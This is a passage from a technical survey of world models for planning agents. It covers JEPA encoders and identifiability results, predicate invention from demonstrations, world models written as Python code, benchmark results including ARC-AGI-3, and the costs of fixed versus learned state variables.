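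Later work supports part of this. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) studied two board games and three Atari games, using versions of MuZero also trained to reconstruct observations and keep states consistent. They too found that accuracy falls over longer rollouts, but that planning corrects many of the errors, and that the latent states are better in board games than in Atari. Newer agents also add a training term that MuZero lacked. TD-MPC2, as *stable-worldmodel* (2026) describes it, learns from rewards but must also make each predicted latent state match the encoding of the observation that follows. This ties the state to observations as well as rewards, although the agent learns the encoding too.

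### Predicting the next encoding

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) relies on that matching term almost entirely. It has no decoder and usually no reward. LeWorldModel, from Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, learns from recorded images and actions alone. Its encoder turns each frame into 192 numbers, z, and a predictor estimates the next frame's numbers from recent ones and the action:

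prediction loss = ‖predictor(z(t), action) − z(t+1)‖²

The encoder produces both the input and the target, so if it outputs the same 192 numbers for every image, the prediction is always right and the loss is zero. Researchers call this collapse, and have tried several ways to prevent it. Many JEPA models compute the target with a slowly updated copy of the encoder and block training from adjusting that copy directly. This works in practice, but Maes and colleagues note that in general it does not minimise any well-defined objective. Other models freeze an encoder already trained for another purpose, so their vocabulary comes from that earlier training.

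LeWorldModel adds a single penalty called SIGReg:

loss = prediction loss + 0.1 × SIGReg(z)

SIGReg projects a batch of encodings onto 1,024 random directions and checks whether the values along each direction follow a bell curve. A constant encoding fails every check. If every projection is a bell curve, a theorem guarantees that the encodings as a whole have a Gaussian distribution. To plan, the agent encodes a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted final encoding is close to the goal's encoding. The designer therefore specifies the goal with a picture, and everything in it is part of the goal to the extent that the encoder represents it.

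V-JEPA 2 uses the same idea on a much larger scale, learning from over a million hours of internet video by predicting the encodings of hidden regions. Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, observes that such a model has no built-in way to turn its state into something a person can inspect. Researchers can train a decoder afterwards, as Maes and colleagues did for LeWorldModel. The decoded pictures showed the overall scene but lost some details, such as the angle of the robot's gripper. Liu warns that an added decoder has its own learned knowledge, so a convincing picture doesn't prove that the latent state contained everything the picture shows.

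With this loss, whether the encoder represents the vase's condition depends on whether that condition helps prediction. The condition is very easy to predict, because a vase that is broken now will be broken in the next frame. SIGReg also pushes the encoder to use features that vary across the data. If the recordings include both intact and broken vases, the vase's condition is therefore a good candidate for inclusion, even if the vase covers few pixels. If every recording shows an intact vase, nothing in the loss trains the encoder to represent its condition, and the first broken vase may get nearly the same encoding as an intact one.

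Maes and colleagues measured LeWorldModel's prediction error when something impossible happened in a simulated scene. The error rose sharply in all three environments when objects jumped to random places. When an object changed colour, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant. A vase that cracks but stays upright is more like the colour change, so it may also cause a smaller rise in error.

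Designers can also combine the approaches. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) replaced Dreamer's reconstruction loss with a JEPA-style predictor and matched Dreamer's performance on Crafter, a survival game on which earlier versions without reconstruction had done worse. Both the prediction loss and the reward loss affect what information such an agent keeps in its state representation.

### When training recovers the true variables

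Even if the latent state contains everything, it may have no single number that corresponds to the door or the vase. A model is identifiable if every way of minimising its loss gives the true variables of the world, apart from some known and harmless ambiguity. At best, training can recover the true variables only up to permutation and rescaling. This means each learned coordinate is one true variable, but the order and units are unknown.

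The JEPA prediction loss does not by itself determine which coordinates an encoder learns. *Social-JEPA* (2026) shows that if an encoder and predictor reach zero error, one can multiply the encoder's output by any invertible matrix, adjust the predictor to match, and still have zero error. Two training runs on the same data can therefore arrive at different coordinates. Adding a decoder does not determine the coordinates either, since several sets of coordinates can produce the same pictures.

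In 2026 several groups worked out which extra conditions are enough. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study the version with the Gaussian penalty. They assume a world of N independent variables, each with a bell-curve distribution, that change from one moment to the next by

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

where ρ is between 0 and 1 and the noise is also Gaussian. They prove that the loss cannot go below 2(1 − ρ)N, and that it reaches this minimum only if the encoding is a rotation of the true variables (possibly with a reflection). The reason is that each coordinate of the encoding splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, and these parts have correlations of ρ, ρ², ρ³ between one moment and the next. With ρ = 0.9, that is 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any bending of the true variables makes the next encoding harder to predict,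 so only straight combinations survive.

A rotation preserves distances, so a planner that minimises the distance to a goal finds the same plan in either set of coordinates. But the rotation mixes the variables. If x is the robot's position and y is the angle of the door, both in standardised units, the learned coordinates could be u = (x + y)/√2 and w = (x − y)/√2. Anyone who knows the rotation can recover the door's angle as (u − w)/√2, but the training does not reveal the rotation. A rule that limits u alone would restrict the robot's position and the door's angle together. *SplitJEPA* (2026) shows that, for the same reason, prediction alone does not separate the parts of a scene that should stay constant from those that vary.

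The ambiguity arises because rotating a round Gaussian distribution leaves it unchanged. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) resolves it by using information about which pixels each variable affects. Suppose that, over all situations, the robot's position affects 300 pixels and the door's angle affects 100 others, giving 400 links between variables and pixels. After a rotation that mixes position and angle into u and w, each new variable affects all 400 pixels, which makes 800 links. The method takes a trained encoder and searches for the rotation with the fewest links, using an approximation of the link count that a computer can optimise.

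Zheng and colleagues prove that the exact version of their method recovers each variable, up to order and sign, as long as no two variables affect exactly the same set of pixels and the effects don't cancel out. The sets may overlap, and one may contain another, so a lamp that lights the whole scene is not a problem. If two variables do affect identical pixels, the method cannot separate them. It worked about as well in simulated and rendered scenes as a method that used the true labels, but they have not yet tried it on a physical robot.

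Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, use the agent's actions instead and do not need the variables to be Gaussian. They prove that the variables can be recovered up to their order and a separate invertible rescaling of each one. This requires each observation to determine the state completely and, for d variables, at least 2d + 1 actions that change the variables' behaviour in sufficiently different ways.

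The warehouse meets almost none of these conditions. Even without the vase, it has three variables, which would require seven sufficiently different actions, and the robot has six. From room 3, the camera can't see whether the box is in room 7 or room 8, so the same picture fits several states. "Door open or shut" and "vase intact or broken" have only two values each, so they don't follow a bell curve (Gaussian) distribution. Many continuous variables don't either. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) points out that angles and viewing directions wrap around, and that forcing them into a Gaussian shape can distort the representation.

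Ordinary robot data can break the theorem's assumptions even when the physical system is simple. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When they sampled the joint angles to fit the theory, a linear function of the true angles explained 95% of the variation in the encoding. With recordings of the arm carrying out tasks, it never explained more than 50%, although each joint was still partly readable from the encoding. An arm carrying out a task spends most of its time in a few positions, and its joints move at different rates. The theorem allows for small departures from its assumptions, with an error that grows gradually, but task data departs far from them.

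Value-equivalent training lets the model drop a true variable entirely. A JEPA encoder can also drop variables if it has fewer coordinates than the world has variables. When Klindt and colleagues tested such an encoder, it kept about as many variables as it had room for and lost most of the rest. Nobody yet knows how to predict which ones an encoder will keep.

Even when all the conditions hold, the recovered variables have no labels. To find the variable that tracks whether a door is open, for example, an engineer would have to open the real door and see which number changes.

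## Learned predicates and models written as code

Instead of a latent state, an agent can learn predicates like those in a PDDL file. In the usual design, people supply the few predicates they need for stating goals, and the agent invents the others it needs for planning. Researchers call this predicate invention. Most systems follow roughly the same steps:

1. Someone demonstrates a few tasks using named skills that the robot already has, such as "pick" and "place".
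2. The system proposes a pool of candidate predicates.
3. It grounds each candidate, so that it can tell whether the predicate was true at each point in the demonstrations.
4. It learns action rules by grouping the demonstrated steps that used the same skill and changed the same facts. Each group becomes one rule, whose preconditions and effects the system finds much as SAM learning does.
5. It searches for a small subset of candidates that makes a good planning model, usually by adding one predicate at a time and relearning the rules.

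### How a robot cook acquires "cooked"

*From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called pix2pred, whose test environments include a simulated kitchen where a robot assembles burgers. The designers supplied predicates for what is on top of what, what is on the ground, whether an object has anything on top of it, and what the robot is holding. They also supplied goal predicates such as SomewhereAboveAndPrepped, which is true when a cooked patty is somewhere above a bun, but no separate predicate for whether a patty is cooked. In some of the 12 demonstrations, the robot picks up a raw patty, places it on the grill, cooks it, picks it up again and places it on a bun.

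A vision-language model used the images and skill names to list statements that might matter, with synonyms and antonyms. For the patty, the list included "cooked", "raw", "grilling" and "cool". The system then asked the model which statements were true in each image. The labels for "cooked" were accurate, changing from false to true when the robot cooked the patty.

From these labels, the system learned rules. Here are two of them, slightly shortened:

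```
Cook(robot, patty, grill)
  preconditions: On(patty, grill), Clear(patty), clear5(robot)
  adds:          cooked0(patty)

Place(robot, patty, bottom_bun)
  preconditions: Holding(robot, patty), cooked0(patty), Clear(bottom_bun)
  adds:          SomewhereAboveAndPrepped(bottom_bun, patty)
```

The digits only distinguish predicates that had the same proposed name. Because labels can be wrong, a fact only has to be true before 80% of the steps in a group to count as a precondition. The system also discards rules that cover less than 5% of a skill's uses.

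The last step decides whether cooked0 stays. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* that the usual score favours predicates whose rules reproduce the demonstrated plans and let the planner find them with little searching. Without cooked0, cooking would change nothing in the model, and the shortest plan would have two steps, picking up the raw patty and placing it on the bun, while the demonstrator took five. With cooked0 as a precondition, the plan has to include grilling the patty, so the score improves and the search keeps the predicate. Adding a synonym such as "grilled" afterwards would not improve the score.

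The search also kept clear5(robot). This predicate becomes false when the robot picks something up and true when it puts something down, so it works as "the robot's hands are empty". This mattered because in half of the test tasks the robot started out holding a patty, which never happened in the demonstrations. The planner could work out that the robot had to put the patty down first, but a vision-language model that chose actions directly did not work this out.

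### Other ways to propose and ground candidates

Candidates need not come from language. Keller, Tanneberg and Peters (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning*, start from measured positions. For every cup and tray in the demonstrations, their system records the cup's position relative to the tray whenever that position is not changing. Positions that lie close together form a cluster, and each cluster becomes a candidate predicate, which is true whenever a cup is close enough to the cluster. One of these might amount to "the cup is on the tray", but it has no name until a person looks at overlaid images of the states where it is true. The system then chooses the predicates that maximise

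total number of abstract states in the demonstrations − α × number of action rules

provided that no plan in the model is shorter than the demonstrated one. An abstract state here is a stretch of time during which no predicate changes. Suppose there are 20 demonstrations and α is 5. A predicate that adds one stretch to every demonstration and needs two extra rules gains 20 − 10 = 10 points, so it stays. A predicate that fits a single demonstration and needs one extra rule loses 4 points.

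Wang and colleagues' system, UniPred, trains a small neural network for each predicate without any labels of when the predicate is true. A language model proposes a name and an effect pattern, which specifies for each skill whether it makes the predicate true, makes it false or leaves it alone. If v and v′ are the network's outputs before and after a step, the loss is

- for a fact the skill leaves alone: JS(v, v′)
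- for a fact it makes true: CE(v, 0) + CE(v′, 1)
- for a fact it makes false: CE(v, 1) + CE(v′, 0)

JS measures how much the two outputs differ, and CE is cross-entropy. In the warehouse, the pattern might be "false after pick up, true after put down, otherwise unchanged". A network can satisfy this by detecting whether the gripper is empty. If the language model wrongly proposed that opening the door also changes the predicate, no feature in the images would fit the pattern, and the loss would stay high. The language model receives the loss as a score and revises its proposal. But the loss tests only the pattern, so a network that detects how far apart the gripper's fingers are would do just as well as one that detects an empty gripper.

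*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) goes further and starts with no predicates, not even for goals. The robot tries out its skills and records which attempts succeed. The system invents a predicate when its model predicts that two attempts at the same skill will succeed but one fails, or when a success and a failure appear to have the same effects. Suppose the warehouse robot twice tries to pick up a box in its own room, and fails the second time because the box is wedged behind a shelf. The current predicates describe both situations as "robot and box in the same room", so a vision-language model receives the images from both attempts and proposes a new predicate, perhaps "the box is within reach".

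If the robot collects data over K separate episodes and the system picks a model that fits all of them, Yang and colleagues' theorem implies

probability that the model's average error exceeds ε ≤ (number of possible models) × e^(−Kε)

If there are a million possible models, 337 episodes are enough to keep the average error within 5% with 95% confidence. The theorem assumes that the vision-language model labels every predicate correctly, which current systems don't do.

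### How well the learned models plan

Three of these groups compared their systems with versions of ViLa, in which a vision-language model chooses the robot's actions directly, without a separate world model.

| System | Tasks | Learned predicates | ViLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | Real robot, clearing and wiping a table | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Athalye and colleagues | Real robot, making juice | 10 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
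| Wang and colleagues | Planning from photographs, cleaning a table | 92% | 11% |
| Wang and colleagues | Planning from photographs, retrieving objects from clutter | 98% | 30% |
| Yang and colleagues | Simulated kitchen, easy problems | 74% | 46% |
| Yang and colleagues | Simulated kitchen, hard problems | 40% | 14% |

The photograph rows show results on new tasks and the best of three versions of ViLa, which included hand-written rules in its prompt. The systems needed few demonstrations. Athalye and colleagues used 6 for cleaning and 10 for juice, and Wang and colleagues used 20 per domain. ViLa ran on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-5. Language models have since become much better at planning, as the block-stacking benchmark showed, so the gap may be smaller with current models.

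Results also depend on which predicates the designers supplied. When Wang and colleagues ran pix2pred on their own tasks, it failed to invent a predicate for an empty hand. In Athalye and colleagues' robot experiments, the designers had supplied that predicate because the robot's cameras can't see its hand. Even with a correct set of predicates, pix2pred planned correctly for only 33% of Wang and colleagues' new cleaning tasks and 18% of their new retrieval tasks, because the vision-language model mislabelled cluttered scenes. UniPred's trained networks handled those scenes better. On the physical robot, UniPred scored 0.78 for cleaning and 0.87 for retrieval, where 1 means every task succeeded on the first attempt. A person choosing among the same skills scored 0.87 and 0.95.

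Yang and colleagues also compared their learned model with one an expert wrote by hand. The expert's model solved 81% of the easy kitchen problems and 58% of the hard ones, somewhat more than the learned model. Both models correctly found no plan for any of the ten impossible problems. On a real robot arm, the learned model recognised only 67% of impossible problems, and for some of the others it produced a plan that could not work.

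PDDL's frame assumption, that whatever an action doesn't mention stays the same, rules out water that keeps heating after the robot has walked away. Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ExoPredicator*, therefore learn processes as well as actions. A process has a condition, an effect and a probability distribution for the delay between them: a jug under a running tap becomes full after a while. Each predicate is a short Python function that queries a vision-language model, and the system looks for the set that maximises

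p(observations | processes) × p(processes) × p(predicates)

The last two factors favour fewer and simpler parts. The agent starts with one or two demonstrations and then practises. It was tested on 50 new tasks in each of five simulated environments, and solved nearly all of them in three environments and over 80% in the other two. A reinforcement learning agent did much worse despite a thousand times more practice. An earlier system also did much worse, even though it received all the necessary predicates, because the ordinary action rules it learned could not represent delayed effects.

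### World models as Python programs

Action rules list which facts change, but a program can also count, loop and calculate distances. A language model can write the whole dynamics as ordinary code. For the warehouse, a first draft might begin like this:

```
def next_state(s, action):
    s = dict(s)
    if action == "pick up" and s["robot"] == s["box"]:
        s["box"] = "gripper"
    elif action == "open door":
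        s["door_open"] = True
    # the other four actions follow
    return s
```

The system runs this function on every state and action in the log and compares the output with the next state recorded there. Suppose the robot once tried to open the door from room 2 and nothing happened. The draft predicts an open door, so the language model receives this mismatch and adds the condition that the robot must be in room 5 or 6. In *Mind-Studio* (2026), a system for games with hidden information, the language model receives up to 20 mismatches at a time and writes a local patch, repeating this for at most three rounds.

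Once the program passes, a planner calls it to predict the results of actions. As *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* points out, the language model then only writes the code, and running the code gives the same answer every time. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compared several ways of choosing actions on a small simulated task. A planner that looked three steps ahead through a verified program scored 7.5, the same as with the true environment. A simple reactive rule scored 5.0 and random actions scored 3.8. When a language model predicted each next state itself, the planner scored 0.0. That planner could look only two steps ahead, and the experiment treated unreadable replies as "nothing changes", so wrong predictions may not explain the whole failure. Planning an episode took 0.03 seconds with the program and 86 seconds with the language model.

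Google DeepMind's *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) applies the method to games. According to *Code World Model* (2026), the program has functions that give the legal moves, their results, what players observe, the rewards and whether the game has ended. A tree search uses these functions to choose moves. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeated the approach on known games. In Connect Four, tree search with the written program won 29 games to 1 against the same language model choosing moves directly. All the experiments in the study cost about $2 in model fees.

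For larger worlds, a single program becomes hard to repair. WorldCoder, an early system from 2024, writes one Python function for the dynamics and one for the reward. *Schema* (2026) explains that WorldCoder's search favours programs that fit the agent's experience and are optimistic, meaning they leave the agent some way to earn reward. *PoE-World* (2025) instead combines many small programs, each covering a bit of behaviour, by multiplying their weighted predictions. It learned two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, from short demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scores only if it collects a key, which never happens in the demonstration. PoE-World with a planner was the only method tested that collected the key, both in the original game and in a version with rearranged objects. The other methods included WorldCoder, which received the same demonstrations.

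### What passing the tests leaves open

A program that matches every logged transition can still be wrong elsewhere. If it predicts 1,000 logged transitions correctly, its error rate on similar ones could be as high as 0.3% (with 95% confidence). A planner that examines 10,000 imagined transitions could then meet about 30 wrong ones, and a single error that makes a losing move look winning can lose the game. The log may also contain few of the unusual positions that a search considers. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* therefore treats accurate prediction and adequacy for play as separate properties.

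Random events cause a different problem. The warehouse gripper slips one time in twenty, so the log contains identical states and actions with different results. No deterministic program can match them all, and a language model used to repair the program may add a condition that fits the recorded slips only by coincidence. *CASSANDRA* (2026) notes that WorldCoder assumes a deterministic world. PoE-World can represent probabilities, but nobody had tested it in complex random environments. CASSANDRA combines code with probabilistic models and uses a language model to help work out which variables affect which.

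Sometimes the repair fails because the program lacks a variable. Suppose the robot can't pick up boxes when the gripper's battery is flat, and the state doesn't include the battery. A patch that explains a failed pickup will then contradict an earlier successful one. *Schema* describes a 2026 system called Alice that uses such conflicts as evidence of a missing distinction and explores to find it. If the missing information is only out of sight, like a box in a distant room, the program needs a memory. *PatchWorld* (2026) has the language model write a program that maintains a belief about the hidden parts of the world, and repairs the program with counterexamples from recorded text interactions.

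### Fixed goal terms, learned planning terms

In Pix2pred and UniPred, people fix the predicates that state goals, and training supplies most of the others. The main advantage is that people can write a new goal in familiar terms without retraining the model. In Pix2pred's cleaning experiment, the demonstrations showed a person wiping a table and putting an object in a bin. One new goal was to put both an object from the floor and the eraser used for wiping into the bin. Pix2pred planned this correctly in all three trials and ViLa in none. If the system later relearns its planning predicates, the predicates used in old goals still exist.

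Code world models don't automatically have this division. In WorldCoder the language model writes the reward function too, so a repair could change what counts as success. To keep the goal fixed, designers would have to write that function themselves and prevent the repair loop from editing it.

As with door-open, a fixed goal predicate still depends on whatever sets its value. For the juice robot, the goal predicate JuiceInCup was true whenever the vision-language model judged it true. Athalye and colleagues traced every failure on the real robot to a misclassified predicate. Whatever they named the predicate, the model could not reliably recognise whether a cup was under the right valve, so they eventually marked and labelled the areas on the table. UniPred's remaining failures on the robot were also mostly misclassifications, in situations unlike its training data.

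Even when the goal is fixed, the planner also depends on learned rules to predict what affects it. In one of Liang and colleagues' environments, the robot had to fill and boil jugs of water without spilling any. The agent learned that water spills when no jug is under the running tap, but not that it spills when the jug is already full. The planner could therefore choose a plan that flooded the table, even though the goal was stated correctly. Likewise, if the designers of the warehouse robot add "the vase is intact" to the goal predicates but no demonstration includes a breakage, the agent won't learn that any action breaks the vase, and the planner will predict that every plan leaves it intact. If the designers leave this predicate out and a vision-language model proposes it, the search will probably discard it because it doesn't improve any plan.

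The invented predicates can be hard to interpret, and their names can mislead. The burger robot's clear5 sounds like the designers' own predicate Clear, which means nothing is on top of an object, but it tracks whether the robot's hands are empty. In another set of burger tasks, a numerical threshold on the robot's fingers tracked the same thing. In a simulated task of boiling a kettle, the only invented predicate tests whether a burner's "z" value is above 1.59. Turning the stove knob makes it true, so it works as "the burner is on".

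There can also be many invented predicates. The juice robot's model had 12, alongside the designers' five. Some led to odd preconditions. In the model, the robot could put a cup under the waste valve only if the cup was plastic, presumably because the cups in the demonstrations were plastic. A predicate about pairs of objects also produces many facts. Ten objects form 90 ordered pairs, so even rare misclassifications add up, as they did for the household planner.

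The candidate pool is much larger than the final set. In most of Athalye and colleagues' domains, the vision-language model proposed over 100 predicates, and a version of pix2pred that kept them all failed completely. Letting the vision-language model choose the subset worked better, but it picked redundant predicates such as both "cooked" and "raw". Scoring subsets by how well they support planning worked best but took many seconds for each candidate set. For the real robot, the model sometimes proposed more than 1,000 statements, so Athalye and colleagues limited it to 25 per demonstration. A smaller pool is faster to search, but if it lacks a predicate that the tasks require, the search cannot add it.

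## What a fixed vocabulary costs in capability

If designers leave a variable out of the model, the agent gets worse at some tasks but not at others, and a theorem about agents in general helps to tell which. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that reliably reaches many different multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, even if nobody built one into it. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can recover the model.

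### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that stay the same over time. Every state must be reachable from every other. The agent observes the full state and never chooses at random. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as "reach room 7, then have the box in the gripper one step later", or a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent: on every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. For every transition probability p in the environment, the recovered estimate then satisfies

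|estimate − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof estimates probabilities from the bets an agent chooses. In the warehouse, "pick up" succeeds with probability 0.95. Suppose the robot will try it 50 times in room 7, and its first action must show whether it is aiming for at most r successes or more than r. It should aim for more than r if r is 30, and for at most r if r is 49. An ideal robot switches at r = 48, which gives an estimate of 48/50 = 0.96, close to the true 0.95. Each attempt takes two sub-goals and the opening action takes one, so the depth is 101. For a robot with a failure rate of 5%, the bound is √(2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / (100 × 0.95)) ≈ 0.032. It would be 0.1 at depth 11 and 0.01 at depth 1,001.

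The bound is weak for rare events. Suppose the gripper jams once in 2,000 attempts and an operator can clear it. At depth 101 the permitted error is 0.0032, more than six times the probability of a jam, so a competent robot's model could leave out jams. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent pursuing goals only one step ahead needs no model.

They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agent failed completely on some goals at every depth, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and improved with depth at about the predicted rate. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that see only part of the state. The result for partial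 observability depends on what the agent can see, because if all states look alike to it, its choices contain no information about them.

### What a missing variable rules out

Suppose half the boxes have red labels and belong in room 2, the other half have blue labels and belong in room 9, and the model has no variable for the label. The planner treats all boxes the same, so it gets at most half of them right on average. Its chance of sorting five boxes correctly is 1 in 32, or about 3%, however long it plans. An agent that represents the label could sort nearly all the boxes correctly. The missing variable doesn't affect performance on the goal "the box is in room 2", because that goal doesn't depend on the label.

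The theorem's bets show that the same is true of any distinction that affects how the world responds to actions. Suppose the gripper succeeds 95% of the time with cardboard boxes and 55% of the time with boxes wrapped in plastic, and a robot has to bet on whether more than 37 of 50 attempts with one kind of box will succeed. The right bet is "yes" for cardboard and "no" for plastic, and each wins over 99% of the time. A robot that can't tell the two apart has to make the same bet for both, so it almost certainly loses one of them. In practice, a robot faces much the same problem when it decides whether to start a job alone or call for help.

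This argument has limits. The theorem applies to whatever set of states its user writes down, so an agent can be excellent at every goal in the warehouse's 220 states without knowing that the vase exists. If the designers add the vase, the theorem no longer applies, because the robot can't make a broken vase intact again. A robot that remembers recent slips could work out that it is handling plastic without a variable for plastic. The theorem doesn't by itself favour learned vocabularies either, since a latent state that discards the wrapping has the same limitation. The advantage of learning is that the missing distinction can come from data, whereas with a fixed vocabulary an engineer has to notice that it is missing.

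### From given rules to learned ones

The classic comparison is between two DeepMind programs. AlphaZero, from 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, but its search used the exact rules to compute the position after each move. MuZero, published two years later, had to learn a model for its search. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, did slightly better in Go, and set a new record on 57 Atari games without being given their rules. In the board games, MuZero still received an encoding of the board and the list of legal moves in the current position. Learning the model therefore didn't weaken play in board games, but it improved play there only slightly. It helped more in Atari, where a designer would otherwise have had to write 57 models.

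Minecraft is a harder case for designers, because a written model would have to cover mining, crafting, tools, terrain and much else. The standard test is to obtain a diamond, which requires a long chain of intermediate tools. DreamerV3 did this without human recordings, by practising in the game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained its successor, Dreamer 4, on a fixed set of recordings and let it improve its policy only inside its own model, with no practice in the game. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds this way, which takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions chosen from raw pixels. It used a hundredth of the data of VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent, and only a small part of the video needed labels for the player's actions. People still supplied the list of tasks and the rewards, so the goals were in human terms even though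 the model's variables weren't.

### Games nobody could specify in advance

Designers can't choose the variables beforehand in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize foundation released in March 2026, because the agent has to work out each game for itself. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent receives a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions, with no list of objects, no rules and no stated goal. The score compares how many actions the agent takes on each level with how many people take when playing for the first time. A score of 100% means the agent completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

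Scores rose from near zero to the maximum in eight months. The figures below come from Zeng and colleagues, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
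| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it selects, while the other set-up also preserves its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's score tripled when the model kept its reasoning and compressed long conversations. The low scores before September were therefore partly due to poor memory.

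Many of the leading systems wrote explicit models. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models, writing the mechanics as logical rules and tracking the state in its own shorthand. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes how Claude Opus 5, which held the record in July with 30.2%, translated games into algebraic notation.

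Other teams used their harness, the software around the language model, to require an explicit world model. Zeng and colleagues' harness has the language model decide which parts of the grid are objects and which properties define the state, then write the rules as a program. It reached about 99% on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), the language model writes one function that reduces the grid to a few fields and another that predicts how those fields change. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games with this harness, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's test of the model.

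These comparisons change several things at once, including memory. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) separated some of these changes by running four versions of one agent on the 25 public games. The first version kept a text description of each game. The second had to maintain a program. The third also received regular prompts to simplify its program, and the fourth had to both simplify its program and check it by replaying every recorded move. Rodionov used two language models at two levels of effort.

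The version with replay checks scored highest in all four settings, but in the strongest setting it beat the text version by only 74.8 to 72.5 and used over three times as many tokens. Merely requiring a program lowered the score in three of the four settings. Switching from the weakest model setting to the strongest had a far larger effect, raising the average score across all versions from 34 to 73. In a later run with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text version completed all 183 levels with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

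A maintained program is therefore useful but unnecessary, at least for models this strong. However, the agent in the text version could still write temporary scripts, and Rodionov ran each game only once per setting. In all four versions, the agent had to find its own variables for every game.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called Astra's behaviour extraordinarily vindicating, though he noted that nobody knows how robust the ability is. The result supports using symbols in world models, but not fixing the vocabulary in advance, because Astra chose the symbols itself. The games also suit symbols because they are small, abstract and turn-based.

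Designers who supply the concepts themselves have done less well on such tests. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a solver with no neural networks that searches for short programs using hand-written pattern detectors. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier, non-interactive benchmark, while ARC Prize lists several models above 90%. But the solver cost $0.000035 per puzzle.

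### What each kind of model costs to build and run

The main drawback of a fixed vocabulary is the skilled labour it requires. Engineers have to choose the variables, write or fit the rules, build the grounding and test the result at length, as with the Mars rover's planner. Much of this work starts again when the task changes. Search also takes a lot of computation. On the planning benchmark described earlier, the best classical planner left about a third of the tasks unsolved, even with a perfect model of each one.

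Learned models need data and computing power instead, and their errors compound. If each predicted step independently has a 0.999 probability of being right, a 100-step rollout has a 90% chance of being entirely right, and a 1,000-step rollout has a 37% chance. For the 20,000 actions of a diamond run, the chance would be about two in a billion. Dreamer 4, like its predecessors, imagines only limited stretches that start from recorded situations, and its critic estimates the reward beyond them. Hafner and colleagues also found that a common way of training video models produced subtle errors that accumulated from frame to frame. To reduce these errors, they changed what the network predicts and added slight noise to its past frames so that small flaws would matter less.

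Predictions from a correct hand-written rule don't drift. After 1,000 predicted moves the robot is still in exactly one room, which is why classical planners can produce plans of that length. A wrong fact, such as a record that a door is open after a worker has shut it, undermines a long plan because every later step depends on it until a sensor corrects it.

Fixed and learned models can both fail outside the conditions their builders had in mind. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that learned to give nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan. When researchers blocked 1% of the streets, its performance collapsed, because it had never learned a coherent map. A planner with a hand-written street map can remove the closed streets and search again. The map would do worse on a problem it has no variable for, such as a flooded street that only trucks can pass.

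### Where specified variables still win

A fixed vocabulary's advantage is clearest when data is scarce. Suppose engineers need to predict how far the warehouse robot slides when it brakes. Physics gives the stopping distance as v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, g is gravity and μ is the friction of the floor. One test at 2 metres per second, with a stopping distance of 0.5 metres, determines μ. The formula then gives a distance of 0.5 × (3/2)² = 1.125 metres at 3 metres per second, although nobody has tested that speed. A program without the formula could fit a straight line through tests at 1 and 2 metres per second. It would predict 0.875 metres, and a robot relying on that prediction would hit an obstacle 1 metre away. With enough tests at all speeds, a learned model would be just as accurate, and it might also pick up effects the formula omits, such as worn wheels.

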